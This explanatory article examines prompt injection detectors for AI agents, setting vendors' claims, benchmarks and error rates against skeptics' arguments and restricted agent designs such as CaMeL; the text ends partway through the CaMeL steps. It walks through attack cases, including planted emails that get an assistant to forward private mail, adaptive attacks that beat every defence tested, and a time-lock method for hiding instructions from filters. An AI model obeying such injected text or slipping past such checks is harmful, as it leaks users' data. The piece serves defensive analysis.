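# Prompt injection detectors for AI agents: the vendors' claims and the skeptics' case

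## How prompt injection detectors work and who sells them

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An attacker puts instructions into text that the model will read, and the model carries them out against the wishes of its user or developer. For example, an employee might ask an email assistant to summarize the morning's mail, which includes a stranger's message telling the assistant to forward the employee's private mail to an outside address. The attack is more dangerous if the assistant is an agent, a language model connected to tools that let it act as well as answer. An agent that can send mail could forward all the private mail before the employee reads the summary, whereas an assistant that can only write summaries would at worst write a bad one.

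Several security firms sell detectors to prevent prompt injection, marketing them as "guardrails" or "AI firewalls". A detector is a model or set of rules that labels text or actions as attacks or as harmless. Critics, many of them academic researchers, argue that a filter that catches most attacks cannot make an agent safe from an attacker who keeps trying.

The attack works because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the employee's request and the stranger's message as one stream of text. Software cuts the stream into short pieces called tokens, and the model computes which token is likely to come next. Nothing in this process marks which text is a command and which is only material to work on. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C contrasts this with SQL injection,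 an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can fully prevent SQL injection because a database can keep the form's contents separate from the commands it runs, but language models have no such separation. Prompt injection is called "indirect" when a third party plants the instructions in an email, web page or document. David C lists detection as one of several partial remedies, alongside training models to rank instructions above data and marking for the model which text is data.

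Jailbreaks differ from prompt injections, though the same products usually cover both. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make a model break its own rules, for instance by producing text its maker trained it to refuse, whereas in an indirect prompt injection the user is the victim. Simon Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection, complained that people kept using the term for jailbreaks. By his definition, prompt injection requires an application that combines trusted text from its developer with untrusted text from elsewhere. Sander Schulhoff (2024) wrote in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* that he had treated jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection until an online conversation changed his mind.

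Sellers differ on whether to separate jailbreaks from injections. Microsoft distinguishes "user prompt attacks" from "document attacks". AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* puts jailbreaks and injections under one heading, as does Lakera's *Prompt Defense*, which describes a single detector for both. The distinction matters when a seller quotes a detection rate, because some jailbreaks are strings of near-gibberish, while an injected instruction can be an ordinary, polite sentence about forwarding mail. A high score on a test made up mostly of jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that a detector will protect an email assistant from injections.

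### Where the detector sits in an agent

A detector is a separate program that the developer's code calls at chosen moments. Lakera, now owned by the security company Check Point, documents those moments in detail. Lakera's *Screening Agent Conversations* applies to the email case as follows.

1. The employee's request arrives, and the detector checks it as user input. Here it is harmless.
2. The agent calls its mail tool, which returns the messages, including the stranger's. The planted instruction is now visible for the first time. The detector should check the text before the model reads it. Web pages and retrieved documents need the same check.
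3. If that check misses, the model may propose an action, such as sending mail to the outside address. The detector can examine the proposal before the developer's code executes it.
4. The model writes its answer, and the detector checks that too before the employee sees it.

The developer's own instructions count as trusted, so the detector does not screen them. Tool descriptions need screening because a hostile supplier can hide instructions in them. Each call to the detector examines only the latest exchange and uses earlier messages as context. The developer has to call it at every step, because later calls do not examine text that was skipped.

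Unlike the others, the check on a proposed action does not depend on recognising hostile wording. Lakera's *Agent Behavior Defense* describes a detector, still in beta, that flags a tool call only if the action is dangerous and nothing in the user's or developer's messages justifies it. A dangerous action is one that leaks data, widens someone's access or destroys something. The detector allows an email the employee asked for but flags one prompted by the stranger's message. It would miss an injection that only falsified the employee's summary, because that involves no dangerous tool call. Lakera also offers a plain list of permitted and forbidden tools. The list is a deterministic control, meaning that ordinary software enforces it without any model's judgment, so every call to a forbidden tool triggers it, whatever the surrounding text.

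The sequence is the same at every checkpoint. The detector produces a score, which Lakera describes as a confidence level indicating the probability of a threat, and software raises a flag if the score exceeds a threshold the customer has chosen. The customer's own code can then block the text, ask the user to confirm, alert a security team or simply log the event. Lakera's *Policies* describes two modes. Detections raise the flag in "Enforce" mode, while in "Detect" mode the system records them but always reports the flag as false. Lakera recommends starting in "Detect" mode, in which the detector blocks nothing. Some customers move the checks out of the application and into a gateway, a server that all traffic to the model passes through. Apache APISIX's *ai-lakera-guard*, an add-on for one such gateway, blocks or raises an alert based on Lakera's verdict, so the applications behind it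 need no checks of their own.

### Small classifiers and large judges

Most detectors are classifiers, small language models trained to distinguish attacks from harmless text. Developers start with a model that has already learned the general patterns of language and fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on examples labelled as attack or harmless. For each example, the model outputs a number between 0 and 1, and training adjusts its weights so that attacks move towards 1 and harmless text towards 0. The model learns what an attack is from these examples, without written rules. When customers report mistakes, the seller can add them to the examples and train the model again.

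A classifier is fast because it is small and returns one number instead of paragraphs of text. Lakera tells customers to expect an answer within 150 milliseconds for a typical request. A classifier learns what attacks look like, so it can mistake harmless text that looks the same for an attack. Lakera's *Guard API Endpoint* lists the usual causes of these false alarms: the developer's own instructions passed along as if a user had written them, encoded images, and long random strings. A legitimate tool whose description reads like an order can also cause one.

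Context is the harder problem. A request to forward the contracts to an accountant is routine when an employee types it but an attack when it appears in a stranger's email. If the wording is identical, a classifier that receives only the text, with no label for its source, can't tell the two apart.

The alternative is to use a large language model as a judge. The developer gives it the conversation and written guidance on what counts as an attack, then asks for a verdict. Parloa, which makes customer-service agents, runs such a judge on every turn, and also kept its single-message filters. According to Parloa's *Inside Conversation Defense*, the judge receives the full history with each turn marked as trusted or untrusted, and can catch manipulation spread over several messages that each look harmless. Parloa marks what the caller says as untrusted and summaries of tool calls as trusted.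 This suits callers who attack the system directly, but it would be a poor fit for the email assistant, where the hostile text comes in through a tool.

Judges are slow and expensive, since a large model has to process the whole history again at each step while the agent waits. Lasso Security's *Intent Security for Agentic Anomalies* calls this a "performance tax", though Lasso has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells a faster engine. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* describes both a dedicated screening service and the option of using Gemini, Google's large model, as the filter. A developer could combine the two methods by running a classifier on every incoming passage and using a judge only for the few actions that would do real damage.

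### How to read the error rates

A detector's detection rate is the share of attacks in a test that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. If attacks are rare, most of the detector's alarms can be false even when both measures of accuracy look excellent.

Suppose a company's agents process 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks. The detector has a detection rate of 98% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, the outer limits of what Check Point (2025) advertised for Lakera's product. It catches 98 of the 100 attacks and misses 2. It also flags 0.5% of the 999,900 harmless inputs, which comes to about 5,000. The share of alarms that are real is then

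98 / (98 + 5,000) ≈ 2%.

The detector raises about 50 false alarms for each attack it catches because only 100 of the million inputs are attacks. If 10,000 were attacks, the same detector would catch 9,800 and raise about 4,950 false alarms, so two alarms in three would be real. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% also helps, but with 100 attacks there would still be about 1,000 false alarms, and only 9% of alarms would be real.

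A detector's false alarm rate per input understates how many of an agent's harmless tasks it will flag, because an agent may go through 20 screened steps to finish one task. If each harmless step has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, and the chances are independent, about 9.5% of harmless tasks will have at least one. A system that blocks on every flag would interrupt all of those tasks.

The customer can move the threshold, but reducing one type of error increases the other. The middle row below repeats the example above. The other two rows use invented rates to illustrate this tradeoff.

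| Threshold | Attacks caught (of 100) | Attacks missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High: flag only near-certain attacks | 80 | 20 | about 500 | 14% |
| Middle | 98 | 2 | about 5,000 | 2% |
| Low: flag anything doubtful | 99 | 1 | about 30,000 | 0.3% |

Lakera lets customers set the detection threshold at one of four levels. L1 ("lenient") produces very few false positives, while L4 ("paranoid") lets very few attacks through but produces more false positives. L4 is the default, yet Lakera warns that the default policy will probably flag too much for production use, and one of the rollouts it suggests starts blocking at L1 and then tightens. A detection rate measured at L4 therefore doesn't apply to a customer who runs at L1. The detection rate and false positive rate can be judged together only if they were measured at the same threshold, and the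 false positive rate applies to a new customer only if that customer's traffic resembles the test traffic.

### The sellers

Lakera, founded in 2021 and based in Zurich and San Francisco, originally sold its detector as Lakera Guard. Check Point announced in September 2025 that it would buy the firm. Check Point (2026) reported that the purchase closed in the last quarter of 2025 for about $190 million in net cash; SecurityWeek's *Check Point to Acquire AI Security Firm Lakera* had reported an estimate of $300 million. Check Point has since renamed the product Check Point AI Guardrails, so older tests and newer brochures use different names for it. EconoTimes' *Check Point Integrates AI Security Checks With Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* reported on 1 December 2026 that the checks are also available inside Amazon's gateway for agents.

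Protect AI is no longer an independent seller. Palo Alto Networks (2025), one of the largest security companies, completed its purchase on 22 July 2025. Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* put the price at $650 million. That October, Palo Alto Networks finished building Protect AI's technology into Prisma AIRS, a platform that also scans models for tampering and runs simulated attacks on them. According to Agent Security Index's *Prisma AIRS*, the platform added a feature in October 2026 that inspects traffic between agents and their tools in both directions. The owners of LLM Guard, the free toolkit that Protect AI had maintained, archived it in July 2026 and no longer develop it.

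HiddenLayer, of Austin, Texas, is still independent. HiddenLayer (2026) announced on 2 September that it had raised $100 million in a round led by Delta-v Capital and joined by investors including Microsoft's venture fund and Morgan Stanley. HiddenLayer's *Detect and Stop AI Threats at Runtime* describes its runtime product, which looks for prompt injection and unsafe agent behaviour and can detect, block or redact according to the customer's policy. A newer addition, Agent Harness Security, runs on the programmer's machine and monitors AI coding agents there.

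The cloud providers sell rival services: Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, Microsoft's Prompt Shields, Google's Model Armor and Cloudflare's AI Security for Apps. Larger security companies have bought many of the remaining specialists, including Prompt Security (now part of SentinelOne) and CalypsoAI (now part of F5). Buyers therefore tend to get a detector as part of a suite that also looks for leaked personal data, malicious links and forbidden tools. Testing the detector alone does not measure the whole suite. Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* listed 17 products on 20 November 2026. The index plans to test them in a laboratory, but every entry was still marked "pending".

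## The vendors' case for detection

Vendors argue that companies need detection because they already run agents that read untrusted text. HiddenLayer points to agents that browse the web, execute code and trigger workflows, and attributes one in eight AI breaches to agentic systems. Palo Alto Networks claimed in October 2025 that 78% of organizations were transforming themselves with AI, but only 6% had the guardrails to do so securely. Both firms sell protection against these risks, but the argument doesn't depend on their figures. A company whose employees already use an email assistant needs some protection for it now, and no available patch makes the underlying model separate commands from data.

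A detector is also easy to add. Lakera's *AI Agent Security Data Sheet* promises deployment in under five minutes, without retraining the model or rewriting its prompts. Five minutes may be realistic for connecting a single checkpoint. Covering every step of an agent's work and choosing an acceptable detection threshold will take longer, though probably less time than rebuilding the agent.

Vendors can also argue that most attackers are not experts. Lakera's *Advanced Prompt Defense for GenAI Applications* says that traditional hacking takes expertise, but anyone can attempt prompt injection. If many of those people reuse known attacks, a detector trained on known attacks should stop most of them. But HiddenLayer's *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* reports that, in its researchers' experience, even attackers of average skill have many effective tools.

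Finally, a detector can be useful even when it fails to block an attack. HiddenLayer sends alerts to the systems that a customer's security team already uses, and lets the team reconstruct what an agent did across its tools. Suppose the assistant does forward the employee's private mail. A good log would show which message caused the leak and what information left the company, so the team could search other mailboxes for the same message. Darktrace's *Prompt Security in Enterprise AI* calls prompts one of the earliest signs of how a company's AI is behaving, but warns that watching only prompts can create a "false sense of security".

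### What the firms promise

Some vendors claim only that a detector reduces the number of successful attacks and belongs alongside other defences. In SiliconANGLE's *Prompt injection technology in focus for Menlo Security* (2026), Ramin Farassat, chief product officer of Menlo Security, another seller, recommends prompt injection technology as one tool among several and does not expect any of it to be "100% safe and complete". Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues at Lakera also wrote in *Gandalf the Red* (2025) that no existing defence is perfect.

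Some of the marketing goes further, and a buyer who read nothing else could reasonably conclude that prompt injection was a solved problem. When Check Point announced its purchase of Lakera, it said the combination would let enterprises innovate "without compromise". HiddenLayer's *Secure Agentic AI Systems* lists "Stop hidden prompt injections" as a benefit, and the company says elsewhere that its product catches attacks early "so an attacker cannot trick the system".

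Buyers can't tell from the published figures how much protection they will get. Lakera and its owner have advertised three different sets of figures for broadly the same product.

| Source | Date | Headline figure | False positives | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check Point, announcement | September 2025 | detection above 98% | below 0.5% | under 50 ms |
| Lakera, product page | undated | 97.7% "PINT score" | 0.16% | under 17 ms |
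| Lakera, data sheet | 2026 | 99.8% "detection accuracy" | below 0.5% | under 40 ms on average |

The headline figures may not measure the same thing. A detection rate covers only attacks, while accuracy is usually the share of all inputs, including harmless ones, that a detector labels correctly. In the earlier example of 100 attacks among a million inputs, a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate. The PINT score comes from Lakera's own benchmark. Neither the announcement nor the data sheet gives a test method, so a buyer can't tell which attacks the firms used or at what threshold they ran the detector.

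HiddenLayer's pages for its runtime and agent products give neither a detection rate nor a test method. Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma AIRS AI Runtime Security*, a datasheet from November 2025, gives no figures for prompt injection. It does give figures for older threats, including 99% accuracy on malware and prevention of more than 90% of previously unseen command and SQL injection attacks.

Protect AI disclosed more before Palo Alto Networks bought it, although only for a free classifier. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* reports 99.93% accuracy on the set used to evaluate the classifier during training, and 95.25% on 20,000 prompts from datasets outside its training. The classifier still caught 99.74% of attacks in those datasets, so nearly all its errors were false alarms. Together with its precision (the share of alarms that are real) of 91.59%, these figures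 imply a false positive rate of about 9%. At that rate, a million mostly harmless inputs would produce more than 90,000 false alarms.

### Gandalf

Lakera's main argument for its detector is that the company has better data, much of it from a game called Gandalf. In the game, which Lakera put online in May 2023, a language model has a secret password and the player tries to extract it. Each level has a different defence, and the player must enter the correct password to advance. This rule also labels the data, because a correct password shows that an attack worked.

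By early 2025 more than a million players had submitted over 40 million prompts and password guesses, according to Pfister and colleagues. Check Point put the collection at more than 80 million attack patterns that September. Lakera bases its detector on a database that combines material from the game with open-source data, its own research and what it learns from AI applications in use. It can therefore train the detector on players' new tricks before criminals use them on a customer.

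But the game is a narrow source of attacks. A Gandalf player types directly to the model to get a password, while the stranger who writes to the email assistant hides a request for an action among ordinary mail. HiddenLayer, a competitor, warns that attacks from such contests have narrow goals that don't match those of real attacks. It advises against benchmarking with a 280,000-row dataset that Lakera released from a similar contest, partly because the entries are repetitive and unlabeled.

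### Weighing security against usability

*Gandalf the Red*, a peer-reviewed paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, is Lakera's most detailed public account of how to judge a defence. Pfister and colleagues object that most tests use fixed attacks and ignore the harm a defence does to ordinary users. They propose the Dynamic Security Utility Threat Model (D-SEC), which treats attackers and users separately and covers whole sessions instead of single prompts. An attacker can read each response and try again. If the tenth attempt is the first to work, the session counts as a win for the attacker under D-SEC, while an ordinary detection rate would be 90%.

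The developer's aim is to maximize

V = (1 − λ) × Q + λ × R.

The researchers measure security, Q, as the share of attackers who never succeed, and usefulness, R, as the share of ordinary users who finish a session without a block. The developer chooses λ, a number between 0 and 1, to set how much usefulness counts. Suppose one defence stops 90% of attackers and lets 95% of users finish, while a stricter one stops 99% of attackers but lets only 70% of users finish. At λ = 0.5, the milder defence scores higher, 0.925 to 0.845. At λ = 0.1, where security counts for much more, the stricter one scores higher, 0.961 to 0.905.

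The researchers measured these quantities by running a randomized version of the game from 1 October to 7 November 2024. They collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players. Each player faced one of three OpenAI models in one of three roles: an open-ended chatbot, a chatbot limited to certain topics, or a summarizer. The main defences were a search for forbidden strings, a second model call acting as judge, and detailed instructions on what to refuse. The last level combined all three. The experiment did not include Lakera's commercial detector, so the results support the firm's general approach but do not test the detector's advertised 98%.

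The researchers also sent harmless requests through the same defences. The share blocked differed greatly between 60 requests they had written to resemble attacks and 1,000 ordinary ones. The detailed instructions also made the model's answers shorter even when nothing was blocked, a drawback that a false positive rate doesn't measure.

From these experiments came three recommendations: restrict the application, layer the defences and adapt them to the attacker.

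The game was harder to beat when the model's task was more restricted. Against GPT-4, players solved an average of 1.73 levels when the model was an open-ended chatbot, 1.37 when it kept to certain topics and 1.28 when it only summarized. The order was the same for the other two models.

Layering, which security engineers call defence in depth, works if the layers make different mistakes. The researchers took the last prompt from each session and resubmitted it to the three main defences. Only 14.5% of these attacks were blocked by all three, so each defence caught some that another missed. Players who reached the combined level had already beaten each defence separately, yet only 2.9% to 6.4% of them beat the combination, depending on the model's role. This is good evidence for adding a detector to other protections, but weaker evidence about criminals, because players had nothing to gain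 by continuing and could stop when bored.

False alarms also add up across layers if any one layer can block a request. The researchers therefore searched the possible voting rules. Depending on λ, the best rule lay somewhere between blocking when one defence flagged a request and blocking only when all of them did.

The adaptive defence ended a session after a set number of flags. With a limit of three, it stopped 75% of the attacks that had slipped past the combined defence, but it also locked out some harmless users who reached the limit. A lockout suits a public chatbot, where it ends the attacker's own session, better than it suits the email assistant, where it would interrupt the employee under attack and the stranger could send another message.

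Pfister and colleagues acknowledge that password extraction is a narrow task and that they put more work into some defences than others. Their results therefore don't show which type of defence is best.

### Benchmarks built by sellers

Lakera's PINT benchmark, short for Prompt Injection Test, compares detectors on 3,007 English inputs. The attacks include jailbreaks, as well as injections from public datasets and Lakera's private database. Some injections are inside much longer documents. The harmless inputs include chat messages, public documents and "hard negatives", which contain phrases typical of attacks. Lakera says the mix of harmless and hostile inputs closely matches what it sees in practice.

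The benchmark gives a detector each input as a single piece of text and compares its yes-or-no output with Lakera's label. Lakera (2024) publishes one percentage per detector, without separate detection and false positive rates, and its description of the benchmark doesn't give the formula for that percentage. The format also leaves out context that can distinguish an employee's request from a stranger's.

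Lakera built the test and ranks first on it. Alice, another vendor, also ranked first in its own benchmark, which tested six detectors on more than 28,000 prompts in 13 languages (Johnston, 2025, *Alice AI Security Benchmark Report Summary*). The table below compares the two benchmarks.

| Detector | PINT score | PINT test date | Attacks detected (Alice) | False positives (Alice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
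| Lakera Guard | 98.10% | June 2024 | not tested | not tested |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 92.76% | February 2025 | 46.3% | 9.8% |
| Protect AI's open model | 91.57% | June 2024 | 72.3% | 27.5% |
| Meta Prompt Guard (Alice tested version 2) | 90.45% | July 2024 | 51.1% | 7.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 84.35% | April 2024 | 27.3% | 2.8% |
| WhyLabs LangKit | 80.02% | June 2024 | not tested | not tested |
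| Deepset's open model | 57.73% | June 2024 | 95.5% | 77.0% |
| Alice | not tested | | 82.6% | 5.4% |

Lakera's list also includes an older Protect AI model and three other open models, which scored between 56% and 89%. Alice ranked itself first on a measure that combines detection with precision. Deepset's model caught more attacks, but only by flagging most of the harmless prompts as well.

Protect AI's model detected 99.74% of attacks in the company's own evaluation but only 72.3% in Alice's. Much of the gap is probably due to Alice's inclusion of jailbreaks and languages other than English, since Protect AI warns in the model card that the model handles neither. A company whose agents read only English mail may therefore learn little from Alice's overall figure, and one with customers in several countries may learn little from PINT.

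Lakera promises never to train its detector directly on PINT's inputs, and it keeps the dataset private so that competitors can't either. Lakera's *Assessing GenAI Security Solutions in the Wild with PINT* explains why, warning that developers have overfit detectors to public benchmarks "to the point of becoming uninformative". An overfit detector has learned the peculiarities of a test instead of the general problem, so it can score 99% on a public dataset and still do badly against real attacks. HiddenLayer similarly complains that public datasets go stale as defenders train on the known attacks, which inflates detection rates.

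PINT is private, which protects it from that problem but makes it harder to check. Researchers have to ask Lakera for access, and some of the attacks come from the same private collection that informs Lakera's product. Lakera's detector may therefore do better on similar attacks, even without training on the exact inputs. HiddenLayer recommends that buyers test a defence inside their own application, where dangerous requests may look much like normal traffic. HiddenLayer sells that kind of testing, but the disagreement between the two benchmarks supports its advice.

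### From reading text to controlling access

During 2026 the large vendors began to present detection as one part of a wider system of control. On 23 March, Patel (2026) announced version 3.0 of Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS platform in *Securing the AI Enterprise*, writing that the defining challenge "is not detection. It is control". The new version added a gateway that applies central policies to an agent's tool calls. It also gave each agent an identity with its own permissions, so a company can trace an action to the agent that took it. According to Agent Security Index, Palo Alto Networks connected the gateway in October to its identity product, Idira, which adds audit trails and rules for individual tools.

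Check Point (2026) launched a comparable package, the AI Defense Plane, on the same day in March. Lakera's co-founder David Haber, now at Check Point, said the challenge was no longer just what AI says but what it can do (quoted in Help Net Security, *Check Point unveils AI Defense Plane to govern and secure enterprise AI*). Lakera's *AI Agent Security Early Access* (2026) followed in June with an inventory of a customer's agents and their tools, a risk rating for each agent, and the tool list and off-task detector described earlier. HiddenLayer now lets customers allow or deny individual skills for their coding agents.

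Limited permissions reduce the damage when a detector misses an attack. If the email assistant can read mail but can't send it, the stranger's message can't make it forward anything. An assistant that answers mail does need permission to send, and a list of allowed tools can't show whether the employee or the stranger prompted a message. A company could restrict the assistant to internal addresses, but employees would then lose its help answering outside mail. Lakera's off-task detector doesn't require that restriction, but it relies on a model's judgment, so it can miss attacks and flag legitimate actions.

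## The skeptics' case against relying on detection

Skeptics want an agent to be safe even when its detector fails. The best-known argument for this is Simon Willison's.

Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that language models follow instructions in any text they process, whoever wrote them. A developer can tell the model to ignore instructions in email, which makes it less likely to obey them. It still might, because models don't respond the same way every time and an attacker can phrase the same instruction in endless ways. The attacker can also try again with almost no effort.

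A single successful injection can also expose a lot of private data. In January 2026 Willison described a flaw in Superhuman AI, an email assistant. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, instructions in one untrusted message could make the assistant send an outsider the contents of dozens of other emails, some of them financial, legal or medical. Superhuman has fixed the flaw.

Vendors often advertise that their products catch 95% of attacks, but Willison considers 95% "very much a failing grade" in web security. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) argued that 99% is a failing grade too, because if websites blocked SQL injection only 99% of the time, attackers would find the other 1% and break in almost immediately.

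The comparison is a little unfair to detectors, because a programmer who settles for blocking 99% of SQL injections has passed up a complete fix. A company that is going to run an email assistant anyway has no such option and is better off stopping 95% of attacks than none. Willison's argument is stronger when the company is still deciding what the assistant will be able to do.

### The lethal trifecta

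Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The email assistant has all three because it can read the employee's mailbox, open the stranger's message and send email. Willison advises removing at least one. The company could keep the assistant away from private mail, let it read only messages from colleagues, or stop it from sending anything outside.

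Willison thinks the agent's ability to send data out is by far the easiest of the three to restrict without making the system much less useful. Restricting it takes more than stopping the agent from sending messages, because an agent can also leak data by loading an image from an outside site or showing the user a link to click.

Users can assemble the trifecta by accident. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to language models, encourages people to combine tools from different suppliers, and no single supplier can protect the resulting combination. One tool for GitHub, the code-hosting site, had all three parts by itself.

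The rule is aimed at theft. An assistant that can't send anything out could still delete mail or give the employee a false summary.

### How many attempts an attacker needs

Suppose each attack has a 2% chance of passing the detector, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts passes is

1 − 0.98ⁿ.

This reaches 50% at 35 attempts and 95% at 149. A stranger could send that many emails in an afternoon.

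Defenders can reply that the model must also follow the injected instructions once an attack passes the detector. If 2% of attacks pass and the model follows 1% of those, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, and an attacker needs about 3,466 attempts for an even chance of at least one success.

A public challenge in 2026 supports this reply. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his assistant and make it leak a secret. According to Willison, about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts and all failed, although the assistant's main protection was a well-trained model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a few written rules. If the attempts were independent, a success rate above 1 in 2,000 is unlikely. Willison accepted that training has made these attacks much harder, but he saw "no guarantees" against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

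Skeptics reply that neither calculation can assume independence. Attackers learn from failures, so later attempts can be better than earlier ones. They can also practise elsewhere, since anyone can download a free classifier such as Protect AI's. If a message looks like ordinary business, the detector may be less likely to flag it and the model more likely to treat it as legitimate. The last two rows below use invented rates to show how much this matters.

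| Attacks that pass the detector | Passed attacks the model obeys | Attempts for an even chance | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 35 | 149 |
| 2% | 1% | 3,466 | 14,978 |
| 2% | 20% | 173 | 748 |
| 20% | 20% | 17 | 74 |

In one experiment, the model's own resistance and the detector failed against the same kind of attack. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) compared 935 ordinary injected instructions with 108 attacks that planted misleading data. Without an added defence, the instructions succeeded 0.2% of the time and the misleading data 49.1%. Meta's detector, Llama Prompt Guard 2, flagged 34.9% of the instructions but none of the data attacks, half of which succeeded. The detector helped only against attacks that the model already resisted. This was one detector, and a fairly weak one, but the result shows why a defender can't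 multiply the two layers' average failure rates to estimate how often both will fail.

Dependence between attempts can also help the defender. A classifier normally gives identical text the same score, so 35 copies of one email amount to a single attempt. Failed attempts can also reveal an attack. David C expects most attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, and recommends watching for failed tool calls as an early warning. If the company blocks a sender after three flagged messages, an attacker with a 2% chance per message has about a 6% chance of getting one through before being blocked. With 12 addresses, though, the chance is back above 50%.

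### False confidence and missing context

Sander Schulhoff ran HackAPrompt, a prompt injection competition that collected more than 600,000 attacks. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, he argues that guardrails make companies overconfident. Sellers usually test them on a fixed list of prompts that people wrote to fool other models, so the scores look better than they should. He and researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic broke every defence they tested by adapting their attacks to it.

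He also rejects the fallback argument that a detector is worth having because it makes attackers give up. In his live contests, guardrails slowed people down but didn't deter them. This is weak evidence about criminals, because the contestants had come to break guardrails, but a thief might move on to an easier target.

Schulhoff doesn't think most companies need to worry. A chatbot with no tools or private data can do little harm that its user couldn't do with another model, so he sees no point in guarding it. He recommends proper access permissions for chatbots that look up records and an isolated environment for agents that run code. He considers an assistant that reads and sends email a real danger. Schulhoff has his own commercial interest, because he sells courses in AI security and red-teaming (hired testers attacking a client's system). His advice to get an expert or retrain the security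 team leads readers towards those services.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation that con artists use on people. One example from 2025, written as routine office correspondence, worked half the time in testing. OpenAI says "AI firewalling" doesn't usually catch fully developed attacks like this, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the information needed to check it. For example, a detector that reads an email about last Thursday's meeting can't check whether the meeting took place.

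OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so software caps the refunds. ChatGPT has a similar check in case an attacker persuades the model to pass on information from a conversation. It looks for information about to be sent to a third party, then either blocks the transfer or shows the user what would be sent and asks for approval. OpenAI has a stake in this argument too, since it sells agents and wants customers to trust them.

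The UK's National Cyber Security Centre is as cautious as the independent critics. David C writes for the centre that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated, and that security teams can't remove the remaining risk with a product. He tells buyers to "beware" of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. HiddenLayer's marketing makes this claim. He prefers sellers who understand how they reduce the risk, and suggests that a system that can't tolerate what remains may be a poor use for a language model.

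### A theorem about filters

Skeptics can also cite *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), which proves mathematically that some language models can't have an efficient prompt filter. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser is one of the paper's authors.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computing to solve. Solving the one in the paper means computing

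r^(2^t) mod n,

where n is the product of two secret prime numbers. The puzzle's creator knows the primes and can take a shortcut. Cryptographers assume that everyone else has to square r, then square the result, and so on t times, and that extra processors don't help.

In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful instruction using the puzzle's solution. The encrypted text looks random, so the attacker can use it in place of the random choices a language model makes when it writes. The resulting prompt reads like a harmless one. The target model recovers the encrypted text from the prompt, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time, and without the solution it can't tell the prompt from a harmless one.

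The theorem shows that such a model can exist, but the researchers had to design one that looks for hidden puzzles, and they admit that its behaviour may be "contrived". The theorem also requires the filter to be considerably faster than the model, which is true of a small classifier but not of a judge as large as the model. Ball and colleagues extend the result to more powerful filters, but only if the model cooperates with the attacker through secret or public keys. Another theorem covers filters on a model's answers, again using a specially constructed model and definition of harm.

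The paper is about people extracting harmful text from a model, and it doesn't analyse agents or limits on their tools. It rules out a fast filter that works for every possible model, but it doesn't estimate how many attacks a commercial detector will miss in ordinary email. Ball and colleagues counter that contrived weaknesses have foreshadowed real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain.

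### Limiting what an agent can do

Most of the skeptics want to protect the agent by restricting its actions. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose as a general rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, its design must make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They accept that detectors "raise the bar", because an attacker has to fool both the detector and the model, but they want a guarantee that doesn't depend on either. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer that guarantee with current models, so they describe six more limited designs.

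| Design | Restriction | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads untrusted text | Alter the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no | Get the hostile document misclassified |
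| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads untrusted text; the model with tools never sees it | Corrupt the text that the first model produces |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before any untrusted text arrives | Corrupt the data that the program handles |
| Context minimization | Software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the initial action, such as a database search |

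How much usefulness an agent loses depends on its job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little from planning ahead, because the right sequence of actions rarely depends on what a stranger's message says. A database agent loses more, because if it can't see the results of a search, it can't judge whether they answer the question or whether to search again.

The research team had ties to vendors. It included staff of Invariant Labs, an AI security startup, and Václav Volhejn, who did his part of the work while at Lakera. The paper also suggests using detectors to screen a company knowledge base too large for people to check.

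### CaMeL

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, is the best-known implementation of these ideas. It builds on the dual-LLM design that Willison proposed in 2023. If the employee asks it to send a reminder to Bob, whose address is in the latest email, CaMeL works as follows.

1. A privileged model reads only the employee's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, finds Bob's address in it and sends the reminder.
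2. Ordinary software runs the program. When the program needs something from the email, a quarantined model reads the text and returns the address. This model has no tools, and the privileged model never sees the email.
3. The software tracks where each piece of data came from. It marks the address as untrusted, because the address came from an email.
4. Before sending, the software checks a security policy. It might allow known addresses and ask the employee to approve any other.

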